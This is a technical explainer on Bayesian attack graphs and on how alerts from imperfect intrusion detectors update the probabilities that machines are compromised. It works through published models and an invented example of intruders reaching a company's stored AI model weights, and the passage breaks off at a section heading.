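# Updating compromise probabilities from intrusion alerts with imperfect sensors

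## Attack graphs, Bayesian networks and alerts

An attack graph maps the ways an intruder could move through a computer network. Its nodes are footholds, such as control of a laptop, a stolen password or access to a file store, and its arrows are the steps from one foothold to the next. A Bayesian attack graph adds a probability to each step, so an analyst can calculate how likely it is that an intruder has reached any given foothold.

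Most organisations also run intrusion detection systems, programs that monitor machines and traffic and raise an alert when something looks like an attack. An alert is often weak evidence of a break-in, because detectors miss real attacks and raise alarms over harmless activity. A Bayesian attack graph lets the analyst weigh each alert, or the absence of one, by the detector's reliability and the routes an intruder would have needed to take.

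### Mapping the steps of an attack

Ordinary scanning tools check machines one at a time for known weaknesses. Phillips and Swiler (1998), in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, pointed out that such tools do not identify linked attacks, which can do more harm than any single attack. For example, a flaw in a web server and an unsafe setting on a file server may each seem tolerable but together open a route to the files. Phillips and Swiler's system matched a library of known attack steps with a description of the network and a profile of the attacker's skills to produce a graph whose edges have probabilities of success.

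Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002), in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, define an attack graph as a compact representation of all the paths that end with the intruder achieving their goal. Red teams, specialists who play the attacker, then drew these graphs by hand. Sheyner and Wing (2004), in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, reproduce one that filled a whiteboard from floor to ceiling. Their software builds the graph from scans of each machine and a record of which machines can reach which others.

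*Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) cites a survey of more than 180 studies that found over 90 distinct definitions of "attack graph". One difference that affects the arithmetic is what a node represents. In some graphs, each node describes the state of the whole network, and the number of nodes explodes as the network grows. In others, which Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2015) call logical attack graphs in *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, each node is a single condition, such as "the intruder has user rights on this host". Logical attack graphs stay much smaller because they assume that an intruder never gives up a privilege once gained, so the order in which privileges are gained doesn't matter. Bayesian attack graphs are normally of this kind.

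### Adding probabilities

Liu and Man first proposed Bayesian attack graphs in *Network vulnerability assessment using Bayesian networks* (2005), according to the survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013). A Bayesian network is a set of uncertain variables joined by arrows, each running from a parent to a child whose probability depends on the parent's state. In an attack graph, each variable is usually true or false, depending on whether the intruder has a particular foothold. Every child has a conditional probability table, which gives its probability for each combination of its parents' states. A variable without parents needs only one probability.

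Xie, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Using Bayesian Networks for Cyber Security Analysis*, give an example of a node with three parents. An intruder can access the files on a file server if the intruder controls the web server, the web server can contact the file server over a file-sharing protocol, and the file server shares a folder with the web server. The probability of access is 0.8 when all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise, which makes this an AND node. The 0.8 is below 1 because the intruder may fail or may never try. Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray (2012), in *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs*, multiply the probabilities of individual exploits when all of them must succeed.

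An OR node needs only one true parent. The usual way to fill in its table is the noisy-OR rule, which Srinivas, in *A Generalization of the Noisy-Or Model*, explains as an OR gate with unreliable input wires: each wire may fail, independently of the others, and the output is false only if no signal gets through. For an intruder with k open routes to a target, which succeed with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, the rule is

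P(target reached) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

Under noisy-OR, if two routes work with probabilities 0.8 and 0.7, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94. A node with ten parents has 1,024 rows in its table, and noisy-OR fills all of them from ten numbers. The formula assumes that routes fail independently, so it overstates the chance that at least one works if both depend on the same unpatched program.

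The zeros in these tables are also assumptions. They are correct only if the graph contains every possible route, which no real graph does. Poolsappasit and colleagues suggest replacing them with small probabilities to allow for zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws unknown to the defenders. In *Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment*, Aguessy, Bettan and colleagues (2016) include such a probability in the table for every machine. Choosing its size is harder. In *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference*, Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2016) found no method in the literature beyond asking the administrator to guess.

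The probabilities of the known steps are also rough. Researchers commonly derive them from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public scheme for rating software flaws. Xie and colleagues, for instance, assign a success probability of 85% to attacks the system rates as low in complexity, 75% to medium and 25% to high. In their 2015 paper, Muñoz-González and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure the impact of a flaw rather than the chance of exploiting it, but use them because they have nothing better.

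A Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, but real networks are full of them because almost any machine on an office network can attack any other. The common remedy is to assume that an intruder never returns to a machine already taken. Aguessy and colleagues object that earlier models used this assumption to delete steps arbitrarily, including steps a real intruder might choose. Their model instead lists every path separately, which keeps all the steps but makes the number of nodes grow very rapidly.

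Once the tables are complete, multiplying the relevant entries gives the probability of any one complete state of the network, and adding up the states in which a node is true gives the probability of that node. Nodes that share an ancestor can't simply be treated as independent. In a small example from Poolsappasit and colleagues, a remote attacker is active with probability 0.7 and can exploit either of two flaws in a server, with probabilities 0.85 and 0.7. Exploiting the first flaw gives full control of the server with probability 0.65, and exploiting the second gives it with certainty. The overall probabilities are about 0.60 and 0.49 for the two exploits and 0.61 for full control. Treating the exploits as independent would give about 0.69 for full control, which is too high because both depend on the same attacker being active.

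### What could happen and what has happened

The 0.61 in that example is a prior, the probability of compromise before the analyst takes a piece of evidence into account. Much of this literature calls it the "unconditional probability" and uses "prior" only for nodes without parents. Bayes' rule is the formula for updating the prior to the posterior, the probability after the evidence is taken into account.

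Poolsappasit and colleagues use priors for static risk assessment and posteriors for dynamic risk assessment. In static assessment, before a system goes into service, the administrator computes the probability of every node, looks for weak spots and hardens the network until the risk is acceptable. Dynamic assessment starts when something happens on the running system. If the administrator learns that an attacker has taken over the server in the example, the probability that the attacker had exploited the flaw that leads to certain control rises from 0.49 to 0.81. Evidence at one node thus changes the probabilities of both the earlier steps that may explain it and the later steps that it makes easier.

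In their 2016 paper, Muñoz-González and colleagues work through an example of a small company network in which the attacker's target is a database server. The prior probability that the server is compromised is 79.9%. It rises to 84.8% after an alert at the mail server, then falls to 24.2% if the administrator patches the flaw that connects the mail server to the database. Both this calculation and the one by Poolsappasit and colleagues treat the evidence of compromise as certain.

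The model assumes an attacker on the internet who is willing to try, so 79.9% is the chance that such an attacker would reach the database, not the chance that somebody is already in it. Xie and colleagues compare this to an open door, which is easy to walk through but leads to no burglary until a burglar comes by. The ease of an attack is enough for planning. To judge whether an attack is actually happening, they add an extra parent node to important steps. This node is true only if an attacker is acting, and it has its own probability.

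In their 2015 paper, Muñoz-González and colleagues argue against including uncertainty about the attacker in the graph, and fix the attacker's starting node at probability 1. They show that with a starting value of 0.7, firm evidence at one node raises the probability of every other node, including one on a path that the evidence does not touch, and they call this misleading. Their objection is reasonable for static analysis. But if the question is whether a break-in has occurred, the rise seems right, because proof that an attacker exists is a reason to worry about every route that attacker might have used. In their example, firm evidence leads to the same posteriors for either starting value. The starting value still matters when an alert may be false, because there may have been no attacker.

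### A running example

The network in this example is imaginary and its numbers are invented. A company keeps the weights of an AI model, the numbers that result from training and that anyone would need in order to run the model, in a file store on a computing cluster. Its security team wants to know whether an intruder has reached that store in a given week. Four nodes describe the possibilities:

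- **F**: the intruder controls a staff laptop. Probability 0.05.
- **C**: the intruder has stolen credentials for the cluster. Probability 0.3 if F is true, otherwise 0.
- **S**: the intruder controls a build server, a machine that assembles the company's software. Probability 0.02.
- **W**: the intruder has reached the weight store. The route through C works with probability 0.4 and the route through S with probability 0.25, combined by noisy-OR.

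The figures for F and S are the probabilities that each event happened during the week, so they already include the chance that nobody attacked. The zeros are a simplification that leaves out, for example, an intruder who bought the credentials from a former employee.

The intruder needs the laptop and then the credentials, so the prior is P(C) = 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, or 1.5%.

W has two parents, so its table has four rows. When both C and S are true, noisy-OR gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.55. C and S have no common ancestor, so multiplying their probabilities gives the probability of each combination.

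| C | S | Probability of the combination | Probability of W in that case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.015 × 0.02 = 0.0003 | 0.55 | 0.000165 |
| true | false | 0.015 × 0.98 = 0.0147 | 0.40 | 0.005880 |
| false | true | 0.985 × 0.02 = 0.0197 | 0.25 | 0.004925 |
| false | false | 0.985 × 0.98 = 0.9653 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.01097, so the prior probability that the intruder has reached the weights is about 1.1%. About 45% of that comes from weeks in which the intruder holds the build server but has no credentials, so a team that considered only laptops and passwords would miss this part of its risk.

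### The detectors and their error rates

*SoK* (Agiollo, Lazzeretti and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 papers that combine intrusion detection systems with attack graphs, classifies the detection systems by method and location. Some match activity against known attack patterns, while others flag departures from normal behaviour. They can monitor network traffic or be installed on a single machine. All of them make errors, and on their own they are poor at connecting unusual activity on one machine with unusual activity on another, a connection that the attack graph supplies.

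Early attack graphs did not model sensor errors. Sheyner and Wing label each of the intruder's actions as detectable, which means it always triggers an alarm, or stealthy, which means it never does. A third label covers actions that have both detectable and stealthy variants. A probabilistic model replaces these labels with two rates. The true-positive rate is the probability that a detector alerts within a stated time window when the event it is meant to detect has happened. The false-positive rate is the probability that it alerts in that window when the event has not happened. The miss rate is one minus the true-positive rate.

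The company in the example has three detectors, and the window for each is the same week that the priors refer to.

| Detector | Watches for | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | F | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Credentials | C | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Outbound traffic from the weight store | W | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.3 |

A false-positive rate of 0.05 means that the laptop detector raises an alert in one out of every twenty weeks in which no intruder controls a laptop. This differs from the share of alerts that are false, which also depends on how often intruders take over laptops. Where break-ins are rare, a detector with a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alerts.

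Each detector is added to the graph as a sensor node, attached to the event it is meant to detect. The build server has no sensor node, so an intruder who enters through it can reach the weight store unnoticed, and even there the traffic detector misses three cases in ten.

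## How an imperfect detector is added to the graph

The arrow to a sensor node runs from the event that the detector watches for, because break-ins cause alerts and not the other way round. That event is the sensor's only parent, so the sensor's conditional probability table has only two rows, one for each state of the event. For the laptop detector in the running example, they are:

| | Alert | No alert |
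|---|---|---|
| Intruder controls a laptop | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| No intruder controls a laptop | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The probability of a laptop takeover is 0.05, so the team should expect an alert in 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 8.75% of weeks. In more than half of those weeks, no intruder would control a laptop.

Xie and colleagues call this pair of nodes, a hidden actual state with a visible observation below it, a local observation model. In one of their tables, the sensor alerts with probability 0.9 when an attacker is acting and 0.05 otherwise. Each sensor node stands for a group of related alerts that other software has already combined, rather than a single raw alert. These groups still include false alarms.

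The analyst knows whether the alarm went off, so it is correct to fix the sensor node to "alert" or "no alert". The event above it stays uncertain. The absence of an alert is also an observation, so Aguessy and colleagues set every deployed sensor to "no alert" until it raises one. They leave a step unset if it has no sensor, so a week without alerts at the unmonitored build server is not evidence about whether it was compromised.

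### Attempts and successes

A detector that recognises the network traffic of a known exploit responds to attempts, which may fail, for example because the target is patched. If the sensor node is a child of the node for a successful break-in, the model cannot represent a correct alert about a failed attempt.

Xie and colleagues give the break-in node an extra parent, called an attack-action node, which represents an attacker's action. The sensor node goes below the attack-action node, and the break-in node can be true only if both the action and the technical preconditions are true. In their file-server example, Snort, a program that inspects network traffic, reports on the exploit attempt. Tripwire, a program that checks files for changes, reports on the files that a successful intruder would modify. Each program has its own sensor node, placed below the node for what it can observe.

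The sensor's placement can change the answer considerably. Suppose an attacker tries a difficult exploit in a given week with probability 0.1, the exploit works one time in four, and the detector has the rates of 0.9 and 0.05 above. If the analyst attaches the sensor below the attempt, an alert raises the probability of an attempt to 67% and the probability of a break-in to a quarter of that, about 17%. If the analyst attaches the same sensor below the break-in, an alert raises the probability of a break-in to about 32%, although even a perfect detector of attempts could not justify a figure above 25%.

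Aguessy and colleagues place their sensors below nodes whose two states are "succeeded" and "failed". They set the false-positive rate at 5% and explain that a sensor may alert even if the attack has not succeeded, so their false positives include correct alerts about real attacks that failed. This is consistent if whoever measures the rate also counts those alerts as false positives. But the rate then depends on how often attackers try and fail, so it would rise on a network under constant attack even if the detector stayed the same.

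In *Dynamic Alert Prioritization for Real-time Situational Awareness*, Kim and Dán (2025) give each exploit separate probabilities that the attacker tries it, that it works, and that the attempt triggers a particular alert. In their simulations, exploits work only 20% to 30% of the time, so most correct alerts are for failed attempts.

The laptop detector in the running example is meant to detect control of a laptop, which is a successful attack. An alert on a malicious attachment that never ran is therefore a false positive and counts toward the 5% false positive rate.

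### The chance that anyone is attacking

Planning graphs usually assume that an attacker is present. In such a graph no node can be true without an attacker, which gives an exact relation:

P(node compromised, given the evidence) = P(attacker present, given the evidence) × P(node compromised, given the evidence and an attacker)

A planning graph supplies only the last factor, so the probability it gives is too high unless the evidence proves that an attacker exists. In the 2015 example from Muñoz-González and colleagues, the evidence of a break-in was certain, so the attacker's starting probability did not affect the posteriors.

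*From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026), which includes a case study of the casino company MGM Resorts, puts the chance of an active breach on any given day at 2%. Its detector watches for suspicious identity activity, such as a password reset from an unfamiliar device, with a true-positive rate of 0.85 to 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.01 to 0.05. An alert raises the probability of a breach from 2% to 37.9%, and the absence of an alert lowers it to 0.21%. Using the midpoints of the two ranges, 0.90 and 0.03, reproduces these results.

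If an analyst instead used a planning figure as the prior, such as the 79.9% that Muñoz-González and colleagues calculate for their database server, an alert would raise the probability to 99% with the same error rates. After a day without an alert, the probability would still be 29%, and the team would be looking for an intruder even though the detector had reported nothing.

Models that do allow for the absence of an attacker do so in different ways:

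- Aguessy and colleagues give each possible source of attack its own prior, 0.7 for the internet and 0.1 for an internal machine.
- Kim and Dán include a harmless user among their attacker types and start with even odds between that user and a real attacker. This is convenient in a simulation but probably far too high for an ordinary day on most networks.
- *ADAPTD* (2026) adds a "clean" state before the first stage of the attack.
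- Xie and colleagues let the user choose the prior for the action nodes, and raise it after recent attacks of the same type.

Xie and colleagues use a separate action node for each important step because an attacker may choose any of several paths. These nodes have no common parent, so proof of an attacker at one entry point does not raise suspicion at another, and the user has to make that adjustment by hand. The running example has the same weakness because it folds the attacker's presence into the separate figures for the laptop and the build server. An alert about the laptop therefore leaves the build server at 2%. A shared "attacker present" node above both would fix this, but the team would have to guess one more number.

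### Events and lasting traces

An exploit may take seconds, but the program it installs can stay on a machine for months. *Reasoning about Complementary Intrusion Evidence* (Zhai, Ning and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes event-based evidence, such as an alert about an attacker's action, from state-based evidence, which is an observed effect on the system. Its example of an effect is a rootkit, a set of tools that hides an intruder and provides administrator access.

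This distinction matters most when a detector raises no alert. A detector that watches for an event has one chance to catch it, and if it misses, later weeks without alerts give no evidence about whether the event took place. A scan for a lasting trace can find this week what it missed last week, though it may well make the same mistake again. The traffic detector at the weight store watches for an event, so if it raises no alerts this month, that is no evidence that an intruder didn't copy the weights last month.

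State evidence can also help settle whether an alert was real. Zhai and colleagues describe an attack on a remote-login service that gives the intruder full control of the machine and stops the service. They assume that 60% of such alerts are real attacks. If a scan then finds that the service has stopped, confidence in the alert rises to 100%, because the probability tables in their example give the service no chance of stopping without the attack. If that chance were 5%, confidence would rise to about 97%.

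The 60% is the share of alerts that turn out to be real, not the true-positive rate. It therefore varies with how often attacks occur (the base rate) and with other activity on the system, as Zhai and colleagues acknowledge. A sensor node keeps the detector's error rates separate from the chance of an attack, so an analyst can revise one without re-estimating the other.

Sensor nodes also make missed attacks easier to handle. In Zhai and colleagues' graph, an attack has a node only if an alert has arrived. When a monitoring tool finds an effect that no alert explains, such as a newly installed backdoor, the system adds a hypothetical attack that could have caused it. The probability of that attack should depend on how likely the attacker was to try it, but Zhai and colleagues consider this unpredictable and use only the chance that the detector would miss such an attack. A graph with sensor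 nodes doesn't need to add the attack afterwards, because the attack already has a node and a prior whether or not anything raises an alert.

Zhai and colleagues treat scan results as certain. If no tool can check a condition and they know nothing more about it, they assign it a probability of 0.5. They mean this to represent a lack of information, but assigning 0.5 to something rare, such as a rootkit on an office laptop, is a very strong claim.

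### One alert with several possible causes

A two-row table is enough when only one event can trigger the alert. Often several exploits can set off the same alarm, and Kim and Dán give a formula for this case:

P(alert) = 1 − (1 − z) × (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) … (1 − dₖ)

Here z is the probability of a false alert during the period, and each d is the probability that a particular attempted exploit triggers the alert. The detector raises no alert only if there is no false alert and it misses every attempted exploit. This is the noisy-OR rule again, with false alerts as an extra cause that is always present.

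One alert in the simulated network has a false-alert probability of 0.3. Two of the exploits that can trigger it, here called A and B, do so with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8.

| Exploits attempted | Calculation | P(alert) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.7 | 0.30 |
| A | 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 | 0.72 |
| B | 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 | 0.86 |
| A and B | 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.944 |

An alert is about three times as probable when the attacker tries both exploits as when the attacker tries neither. Silence is 12.5 times as probable when the attacker tries neither (0.7) as when the attacker tries both (0.056), so an analyst learns more from this noisy detector's silence than from an alert.

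The table also shows that d is not the true-positive rate. Exploit A triggers the alert with probability 0.6, but the alert appears in 72% of the periods in which the attacker tries A, because a false alert can happen in the same period. An analyst who has measured the true-positive rate must take out these coincidences before using the formula:

d = 1 − (1 − true-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate)

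For the laptop detector, this gives 1 − 0.2/0.95, or about 0.79 instead of 0.8. The correction is small here, but it is large for a detector that often raises false alarms.

Similar arithmetic applies when one node stands for many sensors. To keep their graph small, Aguessy and colleagues merge all attack steps of the same type between two machines and give the merged step a single sensor node. Each machine in their simulations has 30 flaws. If each flaw had its own sensor with a 5% false-positive rate, the sensors erred independently, and any one of them could activate the merged node, its false-positive rate would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The merged node's error rates therefore need to be set separately from those of the individual sensors.

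In their formula, Kim and Dán assume that the possible causes act independently. They also assume that different alerts are independent once the attempted exploits are known, but this assumption fails if two detectors share a blind spot.

### What published models assume

Many models of attack graphs include only one kind of error. Muñoz-González and colleagues (2015) assume that detectors miss attacks but never raise false alarms, or that someone has already investigated and discarded the false alarms. *Optimal Detection for Bayesian Attack Graphs under Uncertainty in Monitoring and Reimaging* (Kazeminajafabadi, Ghoreishi and Imani, 2024) makes a similar assumption about a ten-node network in which the defender checks a few nodes at a time. In its experiments, a check misses a compromised node with probability 0.2 and never flags a clean one.

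| Model | Misses | False alarms | What the evidence concerns | Starting assumption about the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 2010 | Yes | Yes | Attempts, or the states they lead to | The user chooses a prior |
| Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2015 | Yes | No | Compromise of a node | Present with probability 1 |
| Aguessy and colleagues, 2016 | Yes, 1% | Yes, 5% | Success of a step; reports from a host detector fix a machine's state or give it a probability | 0.7 for the internet, 0.1 for each internal machine |
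| Kazeminajafabadi and colleagues, 2024 | Yes, 20% | No | Current state of the checked nodes | Every combination of compromised nodes equally likely |
| Kim and Dán, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Attempts | Present with probability 0.5 |

If false alarms are impossible, a single alert proves a compromise, but the absence of an alert does not rule one out. In Kazeminajafabadi and colleagues' model, a node's probability of compromise rises from 50% to 100% when a check detects a compromise and falls to about 17% when it finds nothing. *Resilient Multi-Agent Target Localization and Tracking via BAG-Aware Mutual Information Maximization* (2026) still assumes no false alarms in its network of sensing agents that track a target.

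The assumption is defensible if analysts confirm every alert before it enters the graph. Confirming an alert takes from a few minutes to half an hour, according to estimates that Kim and Dán cite. Analysts also make mistakes, and Kim and Dán's model includes a probability that an investigation reaches the wrong conclusion.

In both of their papers, Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest another way to include detector errors, which is to put a single error rate, pₑ, into the table of the compromise node itself. For an OR node, the probability of compromise becomes 1 − (1 − pₑ) × q, where q is the probability that every open route fails. Kim and Dán's formula has the same form, but it gives the probability of an alert. Here, if pₑ is 0.05, a machine the attacker cannot reach has a 5% probability of compromise before any alert arrives, and a worse detector would raise that probability, even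 though a bad detector does not make a machine easier to break into. A single rate also cannot represent a detector that misses 40% of attacks but raises false alarms only 2% of the time, as the credentials detector in the running example does. Xie and colleagues' separate observation node, which the 2016 paper mentions as an alternative, is the better choice.

### When a fallible alert counts as certain

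Hard evidence is an observation that the analyst treats as certain, fixing a node to true or false. It is right for a sensor node because there is no doubt that the alarm went off. Muñoz-González and colleagues discuss detector errors in their 2016 paper, but they mistakenly skip the sensor node and fix the event itself.

Suppose the laptop detector alerts and the team sets the laptop node to true. The probability that the intruder has stolen credentials rises from 1.5% to 30%, and the probability that the intruder has reached the weights rises from 1.1% to 12.4%. If the team instead enters the alert through the sensor node, the probability for the weights is about 6%. Setting the laptop node to true would give 12.4% for any detector, however unreliable, because the calculation then omits the detector's error rates.

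A probability of 1 is also impossible to correct, because Bayes' rule leaves it at 1 whatever evidence comes later. A thorough examination that finds nothing on the laptop therefore does not change the graph. If the team enters that examination as hard evidence too, the laptop node must be both true and false, and the calculation divides zero by zero.

The errors also accumulate, because footholds in an attack graph are normally permanent and a node that one false alarm has set to true stays true. For the laptop detector, if the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year without any intruder is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. The graph would then show the laptop as compromised with probability 1, even though the network is clean.

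Hard evidence of safety can be just as harmful. Aguessy and colleagues set a machine to "not compromised" if a detector installed on it reports that it is healthy. If the team in the example did this for the laptops, the probability of stolen credentials would fall to zero, because the only route to the credentials in that graph runs through a laptop. A later alert from the credentials detector would not change that probability and would count as a false alarm, even though the laptop detector misses one takeover in five.

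Some host detectors report a probability instead of a verdict, and Aguessy and colleagues assign that probability to the machine's node. This is less drastic, but a report of "70% compromised" already reflects an assumption built into the detector about how common break-ins are. Replacing the graph's figure with 70% also discards everything the other evidence contributed. A second detector that also reports 70% would add nothing, although two independent warnings should count for more than one. To use such a report in a sensor node, the analyst needs to know how often the detector gives it for compromised machines and how often for clean ones.

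## How one alert changes the probability of every node

An alert first changes the probability of the event the detector monitors, and the change then spreads through the rest of the graph.

### The update in odds form

The arithmetic is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 5% is odds of 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

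Let H be an event, such as the takeover of a laptop, and let E be what the detector did. With a vertical bar for "given", Bayes' rule states that

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(not H | E) = P(E | not H) × P(not H) / P(E)

Dividing one line by the other cancels P(E) and leaves

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable the observation is if H has happened than if it has not. For an alert, it is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. For silence, it is the miss rate divided by one minus the false-positive rate. The three detectors in the running example have these ratios:

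| Detector | Likelihood ratio of an alert | Likelihood ratio of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.8 / 0.05 = 16 | 0.2 / 0.95 = 0.21 |
| Credentials | 0.6 / 0.02 = 30 | 0.4 / 0.98 = 0.41 |
| Traffic from the weight store | 0.7 / 0.01 = 70 | 0.3 / 0.99 = 0.30 |

A ratio above 1 raises the probability, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. The credentials detector misses more attacks than the laptop detector, but its alerts are stronger evidence because it raises fewer false alarms. The absence of an alert from the credentials detector is the weakest evidence in the table.

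The likelihood ratio measures only the strength of the evidence, so the updated probability also depends on the prior. In an example from D'Agostini's *A defense of Columbo* (2010), a likelihood ratio of 13 raises a prior of 50% to 93%, but a prior of 7% only to 50%.

The formula also shows how strong an alert must be to justify a response. *From Reconnaissance to Response* puts the cost of isolating the network in its casino example at $15 million and the expected loss from leaving a breach alone at about $68 million, so isolation is worthwhile once the probability of a breach exceeds 21.9%. Reaching that threshold from a prior of 2% requires a likelihood ratio of about 14. The paper's identity detector has a ratio of 30, so a single alert from it justifies isolation.

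### Reading the three detectors in turn

The prior odds of F, the laptop takeover, are 1 to 19. An alert from the laptop detector multiplies these odds by 16, giving 16 to 19, or a probability of 45.7%.

The alert does not change how easily an intruder with a laptop can steal credentials, so the probability of C, stolen credentials, becomes 0.3 × 0.457 = 13.7%. For W, access to the weights, the calculation must also allow for the build server, S. If the intruder has the credentials, the probability of W is 0.98 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 0.55 = 0.403. If not, it is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005. This gives a formula that holds as long as there is no evidence about S or W themselves:

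P(W) = 0.403 × P(C) + 0.005 × (1 − P(C))

With C at 13.7%, W rises from 1.1% to 6.0%. S stays at 2%.

Next, the credentials detector alerts. The posterior from the laptop alert is now the prior, so the odds of C are 0.137/0.863, or 0.159. Multiplying by 30 gives odds of 4.77, which is a probability of 82.7%, and the formula above then gives 33.4% for W. F also rises, to 89.1%, because in this graph an intruder can steal the credentials only through a laptop. W is higher than it would have been with either alert alone, which would have been 6.0% for the laptop alert and 13.0% for the credentials alert.

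Finally, the team looks at the traffic detector, which has raised no alert. The odds of W are 0.334/0.666, or about 0.50. Multiplying by 0.303 gives 0.152, so the probability of W falls to 13.2%. An alert would have multiplied the odds by 70 and raised the probability to 97.2%.

| Evidence so far | F (laptop) | C (credentials) | S (build server) | W (weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
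| Laptop alert | 45.7% | 13.7% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| Laptop and credentials alerts | 89.1% | 82.7% | 2.0% | 33.4% |
| Both alerts, then traffic silence | 85.8% | 77.5% | 1.7% | 13.2% |
| Both alerts, then a traffic alert | 99.4% | 99.0% | 2.9% | 97.2% |

### How much silence is worth

If the traffic detector raises no alert, the probability of W falls by more than half, to 13.2%, but that is still twelve times the prior. Closing the investigation at this point would be a mistake, because the detector misses three in ten cases and the earlier alerts had made W probable enough for a miss to be a serious possibility.

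All three detectors stay silent in about 88% of weeks, and the probability of W is then only 0.17%. About nine-tenths of that risk comes from an intruder without cluster credentials who enters through the build server, which has no detector, so better laptop monitoring would hardly reduce the total.

Silence also counts only if the detector was working. *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (Schum, 2013) uses the term "ancillary evidence" for evidence about the strength of other evidence. Schum and Jay Kadane analysed 395 items of evidence about the 1921 murder conviction of Sacco and Vanzetti, and classed 231 of them as ancillary. A log showing that the traffic detector ran all week is ancillary evidence. If there were a 10% chance that the detector had been off all week, whether or not there was an intruder, its silence would lower W to 15.8% instead of 13.2%.

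### Why the order does not matter

The team could have read the detectors in any order and reached the same result. If they had started with the silent traffic detector, the probability of W would have gone from 1.1% to 0.3%, then to 4.3% after the credentials alert and to 13.2% after the laptop alert. To show why, the table below lists the possible states of the network, averaged over the state of the build server. The third column is the probability of getting all three readings in each state, and the last column is each product divided by the total of the products, 0.0066.

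| What the intruder has | Prior | Probability of the three readings | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, credentials and weights | 0.006045 | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.144 | 0.000870 | 13.2% |
| Laptop and credentials | 0.008955 | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.475 | 0.004255 | 64.3% |
| Laptop and weights | 0.000175 | 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.0048 | 0.000001 | 0.01% |
| Laptop only | 0.034825 | 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0158 | 0.000552 | 8.3% |
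| Weights only | 0.004750 | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.0003 | 0.000001 | 0.02% |
| None of these | 0.945250 | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.00099 | 0.000936 | 14.1% |

Each detector contributes one factor to each row, and the factors can be multiplied in any order. Multiplying them assumes that the detectors err independently once the true state is known. *ADAPTD* makes the same assumption when it combines alerts from different parts of a network.

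The stronger assumption that alerts are independent when the true state is unknown is wrong. One intruder can set off several detectors, so alerts tend to arrive together. Poolsappasit and colleagues nevertheless calculate the probability of a set of evidence by multiplying the probabilities of its parts. In the running example, the laptop detector alerts in 8.75% of weeks and the credentials detector in 2.87%, so their method puts the probability of both in the same week at 0.25%, when the correct figure is 0.87%. Dividing by the smaller number, as their formula requires, would make the probability of stolen credentials given both alerts 287%.

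Order does matter if the team overwrites probabilities instead of multiplying odds. Suppose one tool reports a 70% chance that an intruder controls the laptop, another reports a 50% chance of stolen credentials, and the team sets each node's probability to the reported figure. W ends at 20.4% if the team enters the laptop report first and at 27.4% if it enters the credentials report first. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) gives an example in which the later of two conflicting reports completely erases the earlier one.

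*The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) compares the two procedures. Overwriting follows Jeffrey's rule, while multiplying by a likelihood ratio follows Judea Pearl's method. Jacobs's example is a disease that affects 1% of people and a test that detects 90% of cases and gives a false positive in 5% of healthy people. A clear positive result raises the probability of disease to 15%. If someone reads the result in the dark and is only 80% sure that it is positive, Jeffrey's rule gives a probability of 12% and Pearl's method gives 3%.

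Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's method interpret "80% sure" differently. Jeffrey's rule treats 80% as the final probability that the test was positive, after all evidence has been considered. Pearl's method treats it as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 80 to 20, or 4, and combines it with the base rate of positive tests, which is only about 6%. Jacobs describes Jeffrey's rule as correcting a belief and Pearl's method as improving one, but admits that this is a vague guide to choosing between them. Pearl's method is usually the right choice for intrusion detectors, because Jeffrey's rule overwrites the existing probability and so discards the other evidence.

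### Reasoning backwards from the weight store

Suppose instead that the team has read only the traffic detector, and that it alerts. The odds of W rise seventyfold, from 0.011 to 0.78, which is a probability of 43.7%. The probability of each route to the weights also rises, from 5% to 27% for F, from 1.5% to 25% for C, and from 2% to 21% for S.

The alert has a likelihood ratio of 70 for W but only about 7.1 for F. An intruder who controls a laptop has only a 12.4% chance of having reached the weights, so the traffic detector probably won't fire. The probability of a traffic alert is 9.6% with a laptop takeover and 1.3% without one.

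Schum calls reasoning through intermediate links "cascaded inference" and observes that large changes in the inputs sometimes hardly change the likelihood ratio. For example, if the traffic detector's alert were ten times stronger, with a ratio of 700 for W, the ratio for F would rise only from 7.1 to 19.6. Even proof that the intruder had reached the weights would give a ratio of only 24.9 for F and raise its probability to 57%, because the intruder might have come through the build server.

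### When causes compete

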